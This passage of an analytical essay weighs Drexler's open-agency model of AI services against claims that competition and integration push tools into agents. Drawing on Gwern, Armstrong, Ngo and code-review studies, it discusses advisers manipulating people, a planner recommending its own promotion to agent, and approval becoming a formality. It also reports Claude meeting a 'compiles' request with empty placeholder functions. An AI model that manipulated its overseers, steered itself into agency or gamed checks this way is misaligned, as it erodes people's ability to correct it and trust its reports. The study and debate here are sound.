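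All of this depends on honest advice. Drexler warns against training an adviser to produce results, since it can get them by manipulating the people it advises. Suppose the board would adopt the uncharged block with a probability of 30 per cent after an accurate description and 90 per cent after an exaggerated one, and that the plan would have a 60 per cent chance of working if adopted. If the planner is scored on whether the programme succeeds through its plan, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 with the accurate description and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with the exaggerated one. Drexler would instead score a plan by how well it would work if people adopted it. The expected score is then 0.6 with either description, so exaggerating does not raise it.

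This is an improvement, but it is hard to apply to long projects. The board sees the results only of the plans it adopts, so scores for the others have to come from simulations or expert opinion. The approach also removes only the incentive to manipulate the choice of plan. A plan could still include manipulating people after it is adopted, and Drexler says avoiding such plans depends on how well the system generates and assesses its options.

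### Whether the whole arrangement is an agent

Each planning run in this example is bounded, but the programme holds many of them and passes its records from one to the next. Let *m<sub>t</sub>* be the record at review number *t*, including the mandate, and *o<sub>t</sub>* the new results. The planner is a fixed function *f* that returns a plan

*a<sub>t</sub>* = *f*(*m<sub>t</sub>*, *o<sub>t</sub>*),

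and the programme then updates the record to

*m<sub>t+1</sub>* = *u*(*m<sub>t</sub>*, *o<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*).

A system that plans in separate episodes can still be a long-term agent. A single AI agent could work this way for years. Many agents built from language models work in episodes, since the model keeps nothing between calls and the surrounding software supplies its notes each time.

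Someone who thinks the programme as a whole is an agentic planner can appeal to Soares's behaviourist sense of wanting, which fits it. In the discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, one participant accepts that language models seem to lack preferences that stay coherent over time, unless a prompt or the surrounding software tries to give them some. The mandate and the records do this. Another participant objects that he can think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out. The reply is that his example shows a planner need not want what its plan would achieve, but not that it could plan without wanting anything at all.

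Ngo's dilemma about weak and strong services applies here too. Planning models strong enough to do the hard thinking for people would bring back the danger Yudkowsky sees in a powerful planner, even if they only proposed plans.

Drexler's side can answer that the formula leaves out who controls each part. In an open agency, people write the mandate, can change it between reviews, and decide whether to hold another review. Developers can also score the planner on each plan separately, so that it gains nothing from influencing a later review. If asking such a planner once what to do next is safe, it is not obvious why asking again a month later with new results would be dangerous.

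Small effects could still build up over repeated reviews. Suppose that at each monthly review, planners gave software 2 per cent of the decisions people still made, for sound reasons of cost. After five years, people would make 0.98<sup>60</sup>, or about 30 per cent, of the decisions they began with. This would happen without any planner intending it or any single review looking alarming. Drexler expects senior people to keep strategic decisions, but he also lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a topic for further study.

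One test of what kind of agent the programme has become is to imagine replacing the director and board with a script that always accepts the highest-scoring plan. If the programme would run just as before, then its AI part was already a long-term agent, and the people's approval was a formality. In the example, the script would have needed to specify how much a month of slack was worth and whether a coarser machine would do, and nobody had written either down. As long as people supply such judgements, the agent that keeps the goal for years is an institution that includes people. Drexler's reply therefore doesn't refute the claim that integration needs agency, but it gives good reason to deny that the agent has to be an AI.

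### Criticism of the recent essays

Readers disagree about how much safety written plans provide. A commenter on *The open agency model* expects that unitary AI systems will also write out their plans, so written plans would not distinguish an open agency from a unitary system. He adds that written plans are not enough and that people should also inspect what happens inside the model. Drexler thinks that understanding the proposals matters more than understanding the processes that produce them. He also warns against relying on human language to make messages between AI systems intelligible to people. Drexler's position seems reasonable for the choice between a new coating and a new block, because chemists can test both. It seems less reasonable for a plan whose faults would appear only after years of work.

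A 2019 *Book Review* of Drexler's report, on the blog Slate Star Codex, relays the worry that AI services will be better at meeting objective criteria than at serving vague human purposes. It is easy to monitor "blocks attached per hour" but hard to monitor "progress towards a useful machine." An open agency could stay within its budget and meet every milestone in its contracts while drifting from its mandate, unless the people who review it consider more than the numbers.

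The essays also give few cases. Drexler supports the comparison with institutions by mentioning that human-built spacecraft reach the Moon, but he does not follow any project through its decisions. He is similarly brief about motives. The title *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) is stronger than his own view. He says it leaves out important qualifiers in his 2026 summary of the series, which he explains was condensed by the AI model Claude under his direction and then edited by him. He claims that AI systems can learn goal-directed behaviour without the foundation of self-preservation that animals have. Critics who fear that training will produce unwanted goals could accept this and still be worried.

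One commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* asks why anyone should trust Drexler's predictions, given what the commenter considers an extremely poor record of long-term forecasting. Another credits him with predicting in 1986 that a global hypertext system would arrive within a decade, and recommends reading him for what is possible rather than for when it will happen. That defence applies to the claim that people could run a molecular programme as an open agency, but not to the claim that they would choose to.

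*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide by a writer who has followed Drexler's work for more than a decade, lists subjects he says little about. The first is when people would want agents even if they had plenty of powerful non-agentic AI. One obvious reason to want them is speed. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay that makes a similar case for giving powerful tools to existing scientists, acknowledges that progress would be slower that way than with general AI.

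## The argument that competition turns tools into agents

The loss of speed matters most to a programme with rivals. If a competitor let an AI system run its programme and finished much sooner, the human-run arrangement could fall out of use even if it worked. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that tool AI in general faces this problem, and calls reliance on tools a "highly unstable equilibrium". Agents are more useful because they act without waiting for people, and Gwern thinks they will also become more intelligent because being able to act helps a system learn.

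The essay is a reply to Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI as a safer default. In Karnofsky's account, most software first calculates which option would score best, then either shows the result to a person or carries it out. Google Maps, for example, shows the driver a route. Karnofsky found it reassuring that programmers can separate these steps, since they can then have the software only show its results. But the separation also makes it easy to have the software carry out the best option itself. Dai gives the example of connecting a plan maker to a plan executer, which a rival in a hurry could do without inventing anything.

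### Acting without waiting

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with several steps. As one step gets faster, the others take up a larger share of the total time, so speeding it up further saves less time. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. As the software improves, the firm gains more by removing the overseer, and it might do so even if the AI were worse in other respects.

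People can also become unable to improve a tool's decisions. In advanced chess, each player uses a chess program. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click.

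Human review can start to slow a programme down even if the reviewers get no worse. Suppose 2 per cent of the plans that an AI proposes to a molecular programme have a fault that would delay the programme by six months. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of the faulty plans, which saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 6 = 0.072 months per plan. The reviewer also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the sound plans, and each of these rejections loses a month, for an average loss of 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.049 months per plan. The review therefore saves time overall. If a better AI then halves the share of faulty plans, the saving drops to 0.036 months while the loss stays at about 0.05, and the programme would finish sooner without the reviewer.

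The calculation relies on everyone agreeing about what counts as a fault. Chess players agree because the rules define winning, but in a molecular programme, whether a coarser machine is good enough depends on what the funder wants, and a better planner does not change that.

Gwern also points out that people generally want results rather than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to get to the destination, preferably without driving. YouTube acted on this kind of pressure when it changed its recommendation system. The old system predicted which video a person would watch next. Engineers replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning, a method of learning from rewards, which accounted for what each recommendation led to later. One of the engineers called the change the largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

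Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual circumstances and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

### Learning by acting

The argument about intelligence starts from the fact that an agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can restrict itself to answering questions. Gwern infers that, with enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool, and better where acting does help.

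One benefit comes from choosing which data to learn from. Suppose the molecular programme needs to know at what magnesium concentration its charged blocks begin to clump, and divides the possible range into 1,024 equal intervals. With a fixed set of tests, it would need about a thousand, one at each boundary. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle, discard half the range and repeat, so it needs only ten tests, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Gwern cites a similar general result for a toy problem, in which a learner that receives examples at random needs a number proportional to 1/ε to reach an error rate of ε, but one that can choose its examples needs a number proportional only to log(1/ε).

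A system can also choose how to spend its computing power, for instance by working longer on a hard case, and it can search for better settings for its own training. Choosing experiments may help most. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, because it could explore positions that never appeared in the records. Gwern gives another example, closer to laboratory work, in which a collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system trained only on that collection would have no examples from which to learn gripping.

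These are good reasons to let AI systems choose some of their own actions, but many of those choices do not require a long-lived agent. For example, the search for the clumping point ends after ten tests. Gwern even counts attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to the relevant parts of its input, as a form of action. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, yet it returns a structure and stops. Much of this half of the argument therefore supports design services that can run a short series of experiments, which would still be a bounded task.

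The case for a long-lived agent would be stronger if an AI could learn to direct whole programmes by trial and error. AlphaGo learned this way by playing millions of games against itself, but nobody can run a ten-year molecular programme a million times. An AI would have to learn from simulated programmes, or from shorter projects that were similar enough to the real one.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the claim about intelligence for a different reason. He expects tools and agents to specialise rather than compete, though he does not deny that people will build agents or insist that people must always approve what agents do. He thinks the most effective way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train very large models to predict fixed collections of data. His example was GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. He estimated that its developers spent 99.9 per cent of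 the computation on training the underlying predictor, which he calls an "intelligence forklift", and a light further stage turned it into a useful chatbot.

Barak's figure describes an older generation of models, and developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training. If the proportion still held, a human-run programme could get most of the intelligence it needed from a model that was not an agent, but a rival could turn the same model into an agent with a little more training. Barak's reply therefore weakens the prediction that tools will be less intelligent but leaves the economic argument largely unchanged.

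### A planner that recommends its own promotion

In Gwern's account, people give AI systems more freedom because they see an advantage in it. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, suggests that the tool itself might recommend the change. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. The AI is one of those resources, and may be the most effective. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan need not make this explicit. It might turn the AI into an agent as a side effect, copy its software into an agent, or lead people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice.

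In the molecular programme, such a recommendation could be honest. After the blocks clump, the director asks for the fastest route to a working machine. The planner answers that the route needs 17 syntheses, one after another, and that each will wait three weeks for a signature. If the planner could order the materials and schedule the instruments itself, the programme would save 51 weeks. Drexler's method of scoring plans does not discourage this recommendation, because the planner need not exaggerate if its plan really is faster.

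One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would not create an agent that carries on, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool but not the plan it suggests. Another commenter wanted a technical account of when a tool becomes an agent, and thought future tools would probably develop in small steps from earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents. Armstrong was confident that the argument works in a simple artificial case, but said the real question is how far it generalises.

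The director can say no. In this example, a planner becomes an agent only if people accept its recommendation, so a lot depends on what they would lose by refusing. With no rival, it may be worth losing 51 weeks to keep a signature on every synthesis. A third commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". That gradual change may be the more realistic danger.

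### Decisions that reward quality over speed

Drexler accepts that competition will remove people from some decisions. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, anyone who waits for a human decision will lose to a faster opponent. He calls such decisions tactical. He thinks quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, because they guide action over a long period, with higher stakes and often ambiguous criteria. He also argues that an AI able to make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options, so they would benefit from its reasoning and still make the choice.

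A strategy that people develop slowly can still allow for fast action. Drexler notes that the United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy provides for a swift counterstrike. Similarly, the board of a molecular programme could decide in January that if a test shows clumping, the software may try any of four approved coatings, up to a fixed cost. If clumping then appeared in June, the software could respond without waiting for a board meeting.

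Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, because giving up ever higher decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. This is a plausible prediction about what directors would want, but a less convincing reply to Gwern, because the programmes of directors who keep their authority may not survive. Drexler adds that a decision maker short of time could scan a menu of good options and make a quick gut choice. This would be fast enough, but it is hard to see what the person would contribute.

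Competition could also worsen the options that AI services present to people. Drexler warns elsewhere in his report that if developers compete for demand, the most successful advice may be the most appealing rather than the most accurate. People would then still have authority over decisions but would use it badly.

Many decisions in a research programme are neither tactical nor strategic in his sense, such as whether to repeat a failed test, change a supplier or let one team wait for another. None of them has to be made in microseconds, but hundreds of them could add years to a programme.

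### How much time people cost

Whether people are too slow depends on what else the programme has to wait for. Take an illustrative ten-year programme with four years of design, four of laboratory work and two of human decisions, one after another. If AI makes design *a* times faster, laboratory work *b* times faster and decisions *c* times faster, the programme takes

*T* = 4/*a* + 4/*b* + 2/*c* years.

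If design is 100 times faster and laboratory work is 4 times faster, the total time is 0.04 + 1 + 2 = 3.04 years. Making decisions 100 times faster as well, which in practice means leaving them to an AI, reduces the total to 1.06 years.

| Design | Laboratory work | Years with human decisions | Years with decisions 100 times faster | How many times faster without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 10 | 8.02 | 1.2 |
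| 100 times faster | Unchanged | 6.04 | 4.06 | 1.5 |
| 100 times faster | 4 times faster | 3.04 | 1.06 | 2.9 |

Removing people saves 1.98 years in every row, so the head start in a race to build the first machine would not depend on how fast the laboratories were. But for competitors who build one generation of machines after another, the advantage is the ratio in the last column. Over a decade, removing people would let them complete about 2.5 programmes instead of 1.7 with slow laboratories, and about 9.4 instead of 3.3 with fast ones.

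Laboratory speed can also matter in a single race, because people can think while experiments run. Suppose none of their deliberation had to wait for results. If the laboratory work took four years, the programme would take 4.04 years whether people or an AI made the decisions. If it took one year, only one of the two years of deliberation could overlap with it, so the programme would take 2.04 years with people and 1.04 with an AI. A real programme would fall somewhere between these cases and the ones in the table, since nobody can respond to a result before it arrives.

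Mistakes also cause longer delays when laboratories are slow, which strengthens Drexler's point about quality. Suppose each bad decision forces the programme to repeat half its laboratory work. With slow laboratories, this adds two years, so a single extra mistake would cancel all the time the programme had saved by removing people. With laboratories four times faster, it adds six months, and it would take about four extra mistakes to cancel the saving.

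The pressure to remove people would therefore be weakest while experiments stayed slow. Better design services would increase it somewhat, and faster laboratories could increase it much more.

### When approval becomes a formality

A programme could also give in to competitive pressure without removing anyone. Shah, defending Drexler's model against Ngo, compared overseeing an AI adviser to how he uses Google Maps. He nearly always follows the route, but he checks that it does not send him down a closed road. He argued that if the adviser did most of the thinking, a human chief executive who checked its proposals would not slow a company down much.

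Ngo replied that being in the loop in this sense makes no real difference. The AI would act on its own while a person stood ready to stop it, much as a chief executive now runs a company under a board of directors.

Gwern makes a similar point about Google Maps. Drivers follow its routes and so change the traffic, while Google collects data on the results and presumably keeps testing changes to the service. By this reasoning, commercial use has turned a product designed as a tool into something like an agent, although drivers can still ignore its advice.

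The comparison with a board is less damaging than Ngo intended, because boards do sometimes dismiss chief executives or refuse their plans. Shah answered that people have significant control over today's chief executives, at least compared with their control over a superintelligent AI pursuing a long-term goal. He agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky. Ngo's deeper worry was that if an AI did the job well, people might have no idea whether it cared about moral limits or was observing them only as long as public opinion required.

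Approval is a useful check if the people who give it can recognise a bad proposal and are free to reject it. In the molecular programme, the board could recognise a bad coating by having a chemist test it, but its freedom to reject the coating would depend on how close its rivals were. The ability to recognise bad proposals may also fade over time. Gwern expects people who only supervise to lose their skills, as drivers do when they follow GPS directions. The essay also describes signs that operational pressure was turning the overseers of American military drones into rubber stamps, at a time when the Air Force could not hire and keep enough pilots.

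### Human review of AI-written software

Software companies already have AI systems that produce work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity with AI within a year. The officer measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that engineers have accepted into the main version of a program. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

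The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Towards the end of the study, the company began to route changes through AI review and automatic approval.

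This is much what Gwern would predict, but there are reasons for caution. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, so quality did not visibly collapse, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. Changes written by AI also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same engineers, and drew slightly more human comments, so some reviewers were evidently still paying attention. The company was also unusually keen to adopt AI tools and set no limit on spending on them.

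The reviewers checked individual changes, which is closer to approving a component than to directing a programme. A human executive made the larger decision to double output. That fits Drexler's expectation that people will give up lower-level decisions first and keep the strategic ones. Software also resembles the programme with fast laboratories, because engineers can often test a change within minutes. Reviewers in a molecular programme would have more time to think if each experiment took weeks.

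Other studies of software find the same strain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the growing review load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. In its survey, developers who used AI to help with reviewing were no less likely to have difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The paper also cites the software firm StrongDM, which tells its AI agents that people must not review the code. Online reactions were mixed, and some people insisted that humans must make the final decision to accept a change.

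In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI help closed without explicit review. Volunteers on such projects are not usually racing a competitor, so commercial pressure cannot be the only reason people skip reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes earlier research in which many pull requests written by AI also received no review. But it also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. People seem to skip many reviews and put more work into some of those they do.

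An engineer can keep more control than these figures suggest by supervising the process that produces the code. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using AI to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and the work took 11 days in May 2026. Up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand.

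Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source. But an outside programmer, Willison (2026), checked his statement that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now runs on the new version. Willison searched the copy on his own computer and found the names of 563 source files in the new language.

Sumner read a lot of the new code but could not read all million lines. He decided to translate everything at once and keep the program's existing structure. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. After that, he mostly monitored the work and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one stage he had asked for code that compiled, meaning that the computer could turn it into a working program without reporting errors, and Claude met the request by replacing some functions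 with empty placeholders. A supervisor who checked only that the code compiled would have approved it. Sumner noticed the placeholders and gave the reviewing copies of Claude a rule for rejecting suspicious workarounds.

The Bun project supports Drexler's claim that people can keep making the large decisions without losing much speed. But it had an unusually good test of success, because the new version had to pass Bun's existing set of more than a million checks. Even so, 19 known faults got through, which the team later fixed. One was a temporary value that nobody had replaced, which cut the number of long file names the program could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. The first atomically precise machine would have no earlier version to match, so the people in charge would have to work out what it should be able to do and how to test it.

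## Whether a fixed procedure can settle conflicts between component designs

Once people have decided what a machine should do and how to test it, a computer program may be able to settle many of the conflicts between the designs of its parts. The program would follow rules written in advance, adjusting the designs step by step until they fit together. Engineers have used such programs for decades, especially to design aircraft. If they also worked for molecular machines, part of the integrator's job would need neither an agent nor broad knowledge of the world. How well they work depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another.

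### Systems that nearly come apart

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) explained the advantage of working in parts with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 pieces each. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first makes stable groups of ten pieces, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and finally joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a few pieces of work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent for each piece added, Simon's rough estimate is that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora. An exact calculation gives an average of about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000.

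Simon applies the same idea to solving problems. Suppose a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who learns only whether the door opens will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. A test of a single component works like a click, because it lets one team finish its part without waiting for the others. In the programme whose building blocks clumped, the catalyst and the DNA frame each worked when tested alone, which wrongly suggested that both designs were correct.

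Whether such clicks are reliable depends on a property that Simon calls near-decomposability. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room will be about equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run. In the long run, only the overall temperatures of the other rooms affect it, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the changes.

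Let *r<sub>ij</sub>* be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j* per degree of temperature difference. The system is nearly decomposable if we can group the cubicles so that *r<sub>ij</sub>* is below some small number ε whenever *i* and *j* are in different groups.

If a molecular machine had this property, the motor team could work alone for months. The integrator would need to know the motor's stiffness and size, but not the position of every atom in it. Bond strengths give some reason for optimism. Simon notes that the covalent bonds inside molecules typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while the hydrogen bonds that often hold separate molecules together have about 10. A molecule therefore usually stays intact as neighbouring molecules attach and detach.

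But Simon also describes an exception in economics that resembles the clumping problem. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, so an economy is nearly decomposable, except that consumers have strong links to almost every industry. The liquid around a molecular machine similarly touches every part, so the magnesium that the frame team added for the frame reached all the other parts too.

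Simon also admits that his evidence may be biased, because complex systems that are not nearly decomposable might be too hard for people to understand, or even to notice. The same caution applies to engineering, since the machines people have managed to build may be the ones that were easiest to divide.

### Setting targets for each team

Multidisciplinary design optimisation uses numerical methods to design systems whose parts interact. A "discipline" may be a field such as aerodynamics or a component such as a wing. *Multidisciplinary Design Optimization* (Martins and Lambe, 2013) surveys the ways of organising the calculation. According to *Coordinating integration of multidisciplinary design analysis and optimisation codes* (2026), experts typically use their own models to design particular subsystems. Two kinds of variable link their designs.

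A shared variable is a design choice that affects more than one team, such as the width of the surface where the frame meets the motor. A coupling variable is a result from one team's analysis that another team needs, such as the force the motor exerts on the frame. There are often far fewer coupling variables than quantities inside each analysis. For example, engineers who design the structure of a wing need the air loads on its surface but not the motion of the air everywhere around it. Similarly, one thermometer is enough for each room in Simon's example.

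One program could choose every variable for the whole machine, but Martins and Lambe explain that engineers divide the problem mainly for organisational reasons. Engineering groups work in different places, communicate infrequently and like to keep control of their own designs. Collaborative optimisation, which engineers at NASA and Stanford University helped to develop in the 1990s, lets each group keep that control. A coordinator sets targets, and each group tries to come as close to them as its own constraints allow.

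Let *z* be the coordinator's targets for the shared variables and *t* its targets for the coupling variables. The coordinator chooses *z* and *t* to

minimise *f*(*z*, *t*), subject to *c*(*z*, *t*) ≥ 0 and *J<sub>i</sub>*<sup>min</sup> = 0 for every team *i*.

Here *f* measures what the whole programme wants to reduce, such as cost, and *c* contains the constraints on the whole machine. *J<sub>i</sub>* measures how far team *i* is from its targets. The team chooses its own version *z<sub>i</sub>* of the shared variables, and its private variables *x<sub>i</sub>*, to

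minimise *J<sub>i</sub>* = ‖*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z*‖² + ‖*t<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*‖², subject to *c<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0,

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the output of the team's analysis and *c<sub>i</sub>* contains its own constraints. The analysis uses the coordinator's targets in place of the other teams' actual outputs, so the teams can work at the same time. If a private variable directly affects *f*, *J<sub>i</sub>* has a third squared term for it. One iteration goes as follows:

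1. The coordinator sends the current targets to every team.
2. Each team tries a design, runs its analysis, and calculates *J<sub>i</sub>* and its constraints.
3. The team changes its design and repeats the calculation until it cannot reduce *J<sub>i</sub>* any further.
4. Each team reports the smallest value it reached, *J<sub>i</sub>*<sup>min</sup>.
5. The coordinator uses these values to choose new targets, and the next iteration begins.

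For example, suppose the frame and motor together must have a stiffness of at least 0.25 newtons per metre, so 1/*t*<sub>frame</sub> + 1/*t*<sub>motor</sub> can be at most 4, and the coordinator minimizes the sum of the two stiffnesses as a crude measure of cost. It first sets both targets to 0.5. The frame team can reach anything up to 0.8, so its *J* is zero. The motor team can reach only 0.4, so its *J* is (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01. Over the next iterations, the coordinator lowers the motor's target to 0.4 and raises the frame's to about 0.67. Now 1/0.67 + 1/0.4 is about 4, and both teams can meet their targets.

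The coordinator in this example is a few lines of arithmetic. It has an objective, *f*, only until the calculation ends, and its only action is to send out numbers.

### A positioning arm with one number to choose

A second invented example shows the effect of stricter requirements. An arm that positions a tool consists of *n* identical subunits, which give it a stiffness of *k* = 0.05*n* newtons per metre. Heat makes its tip jitter with a typical error of √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*k*), the formula that relates softness to error in Drexler's early machines. Each subunit attaches correctly with probability 0.99, and one failure spoils the arm, so the assembly yield is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. Adding subunits therefore reduces the jitter but also lowers the yield.

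At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the error is 0.288/√*n* nanometres. If the error must be at most 0.04 nanometres, the arm needs at least 52 subunits. If at least half of the attempts to assemble an arm must succeed, it can have at most 68.

Suppose a mechanics team is responsible for the error and an assembly team for the yield, and the coordinator starts with a target of 40 subunits. The assembly team can accept 40. The closest the mechanics team can come is 52, so its *J* is (52 − 40)² = 144. The coordinator raises the target until it reaches 52, where both teams agree. The arm then has an error of just under 0.04 nanometres and a yield of 59 per cent.

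A program could have done this search with no information about arms, molecules, customers or anything else in the world. People used that information earlier, when they wrote the formulas and chose the limits of 0.04 nanometres and 50 per cent.

Now suppose a later stage of the programme needs an error of at most 0.03 nanometres. The mechanics team needs at least 93 subunits, since 92 narrowly miss the limit, but the assembly team still can't accept more than 68. No number of subunits satisfies both teams, and any compromise between 68 and 93 satisfies neither. A program can prove that no solution exists here too, by comparing 93 with 68.

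In a real design with hundreds of variables, the proof would be much harder. Most of the methods that Martins and Lambe survey look only for a local optimum, the best design near the starting point. If such a search fails, the requirements may be impossible to meet, or the search may have started in a bad place. An integrator would have to judge which was more likely before asking anyone to change the requirements.

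A related method, analytical target cascading, returns the design that comes closest when the targets cannot be met. If it measured each miss as a fraction of the required value and weighted the two equally, it would choose an arm of 77 subunits, which would fail both requirements with an error of 0.033 nanometres and a yield of 46 per cent. Different weights would give a different arm, such as one of 93 subunits if only the error mattered. The method can find the best compromise for a given set of weights, but it cannot determine whether the next stage of the programme could use the result.

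### Changing the requirements

To get an arm that works, somebody has to change something that the calculation took as fixed.

| Way out | What the formulas require | What somebody has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the assembly | A yield of about 0.9926 per subunit, with 93 subunits | Whether chemists can prevent about a quarter of the failures |
| Cool the machine to 200 kelvins | Between 62 and 68 subunits | Whether the other parts work at −73 °C |
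| Use a new system architecture | Two columns of 47 subunits, which the assembly team makes and tests separately | Whether anyone can pick out the good columns and join them firmly |
| Accept a lower yield | 93 subunits, with a yield of 39 per cent | What a failed arm costs |

According to the formulas, cooling needs no better chemistry and possibly fewer subunits than the present limit allows, but the proteins and folded DNA in Drexler's early machine normally work in liquid water, which freezes at 273 kelvins. If somebody had let the program choose any temperature between 150 and 300 kelvins, it would have returned a frozen machine as a valid answer. Setting a minimum of 273 kelvins would prevent this mistake, but the arm would still need 84 subunits at that temperature, so cooling would no longer solve the problem. The program could not have added this constraint itself, because none of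 its formulas dealt with water.

The new architecture uses Hora's method. Two columns side by side, with 94 subunits in total, would be stiff enough if the joint between them were rigid. About 62 per cent of columns would pass their test. If 95 per cent of attempts to join two good columns succeeded, about 59 per cent of the columns the team started would end up in working arms, compared with a 39 per cent yield for a single arm of 94 subunits. No choice of *n* in the original problem represents this design, because the yield formula assumes that a single failure ruins the whole arm. Once somebody has thought of making the columns separately, however, the program can choose the number of columns too.

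Accepting a lower yield may be the simplest answer. At 39 per cent, the programme would need about 2.5 attempts for each working arm instead of 2, which hardly matters if subunits are cheap. A manager who knew that the 50 per cent limit had been a rough guess might quickly drop it. But if the limit came from a contract with the funder, the manager would need to know what the funder would accept before changing it.

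These decisions all change the problem, whereas the search for 52 subunits solved it as written. Martins and Lambe leave such decisions to people, writing that the objective, the constraints and even the choice of what to vary are "strictly up to the designer". But if the programme had set a penalty for failed arms at the start, the software could have traded yield against accuracy without asking anyone. A careful specification can therefore leave the integrator less to decide, but only about trade-offs that somebody foresaw.

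### Where the methods fail

Even when the problem is complete, collaborative optimisation often works badly. The frame and motor example shows why. Many optimisers use the slope of a function to decide where to move next. For any motor target *t* above 0.4, the motor team's discrepancy is *J* = (*t* − 0.4)², which has slope 2(*t* − 0.4). As the target approaches the right answer of 0.4, the slope shrinks to zero, and the optimiser loses the information it needs to finish.

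Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, usually gets close to an answer in a few steps, because the error after each step is roughly proportional to the square of the previous error. Here, applied to *J* = 0, it only halves the error each time. Starting from 0.5, it would next try 0.45, 0.425 and 0.4125. In larger problems the optimiser may never settle on an answer. The simplest remedy is to let the coordinator accept a small discrepancy, usually around one millionth. The motor would then miss the target by 0.001 newtons per metre, which is probably much less than the error in the team's model.

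Martins and Lambe call this remedy the simplest and most effective adjustment, but they report that the method still compares poorly with a single optimiser that chooses all the variables. This fits Ngo's view that some tasks do not split well. But the single optimiser is also a fixed procedure that returns a design and stops, so the result does not support the further claim that integration needs an agent.

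In another version of the method, the teams share simplified models of their constraints, so the assembly team knows roughly what the mechanics team needs, and vice versa. Martins and Lambe cite tests in which this reduced the number of analyses, though building and updating the models took extra time. This suggests that coordination improves when each specialist knows a little about the others' work, although here that knowledge is only a few equations.

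Recent work has made progress but has not removed the difficulty. Belhafnaoui and Diouane (2026), in *Bayesian Algorithm for Collaborative Optimization with Application to Aircraft Design*, replace most of the expensive analyses with statistical estimates of their results. Over 50 runs on a small test problem with two disciplines, their method found better designs than three older versions of collaborative optimisation. They then applied it to an aircraft wing, with one team handling the airflow and another the structure. The final wing met every design constraint, but the discrepancy between the two teams' figures was 0.089, well above the researchers' limit of 0.001. The search had stopped improving before it used up its 1,000 evaluations.

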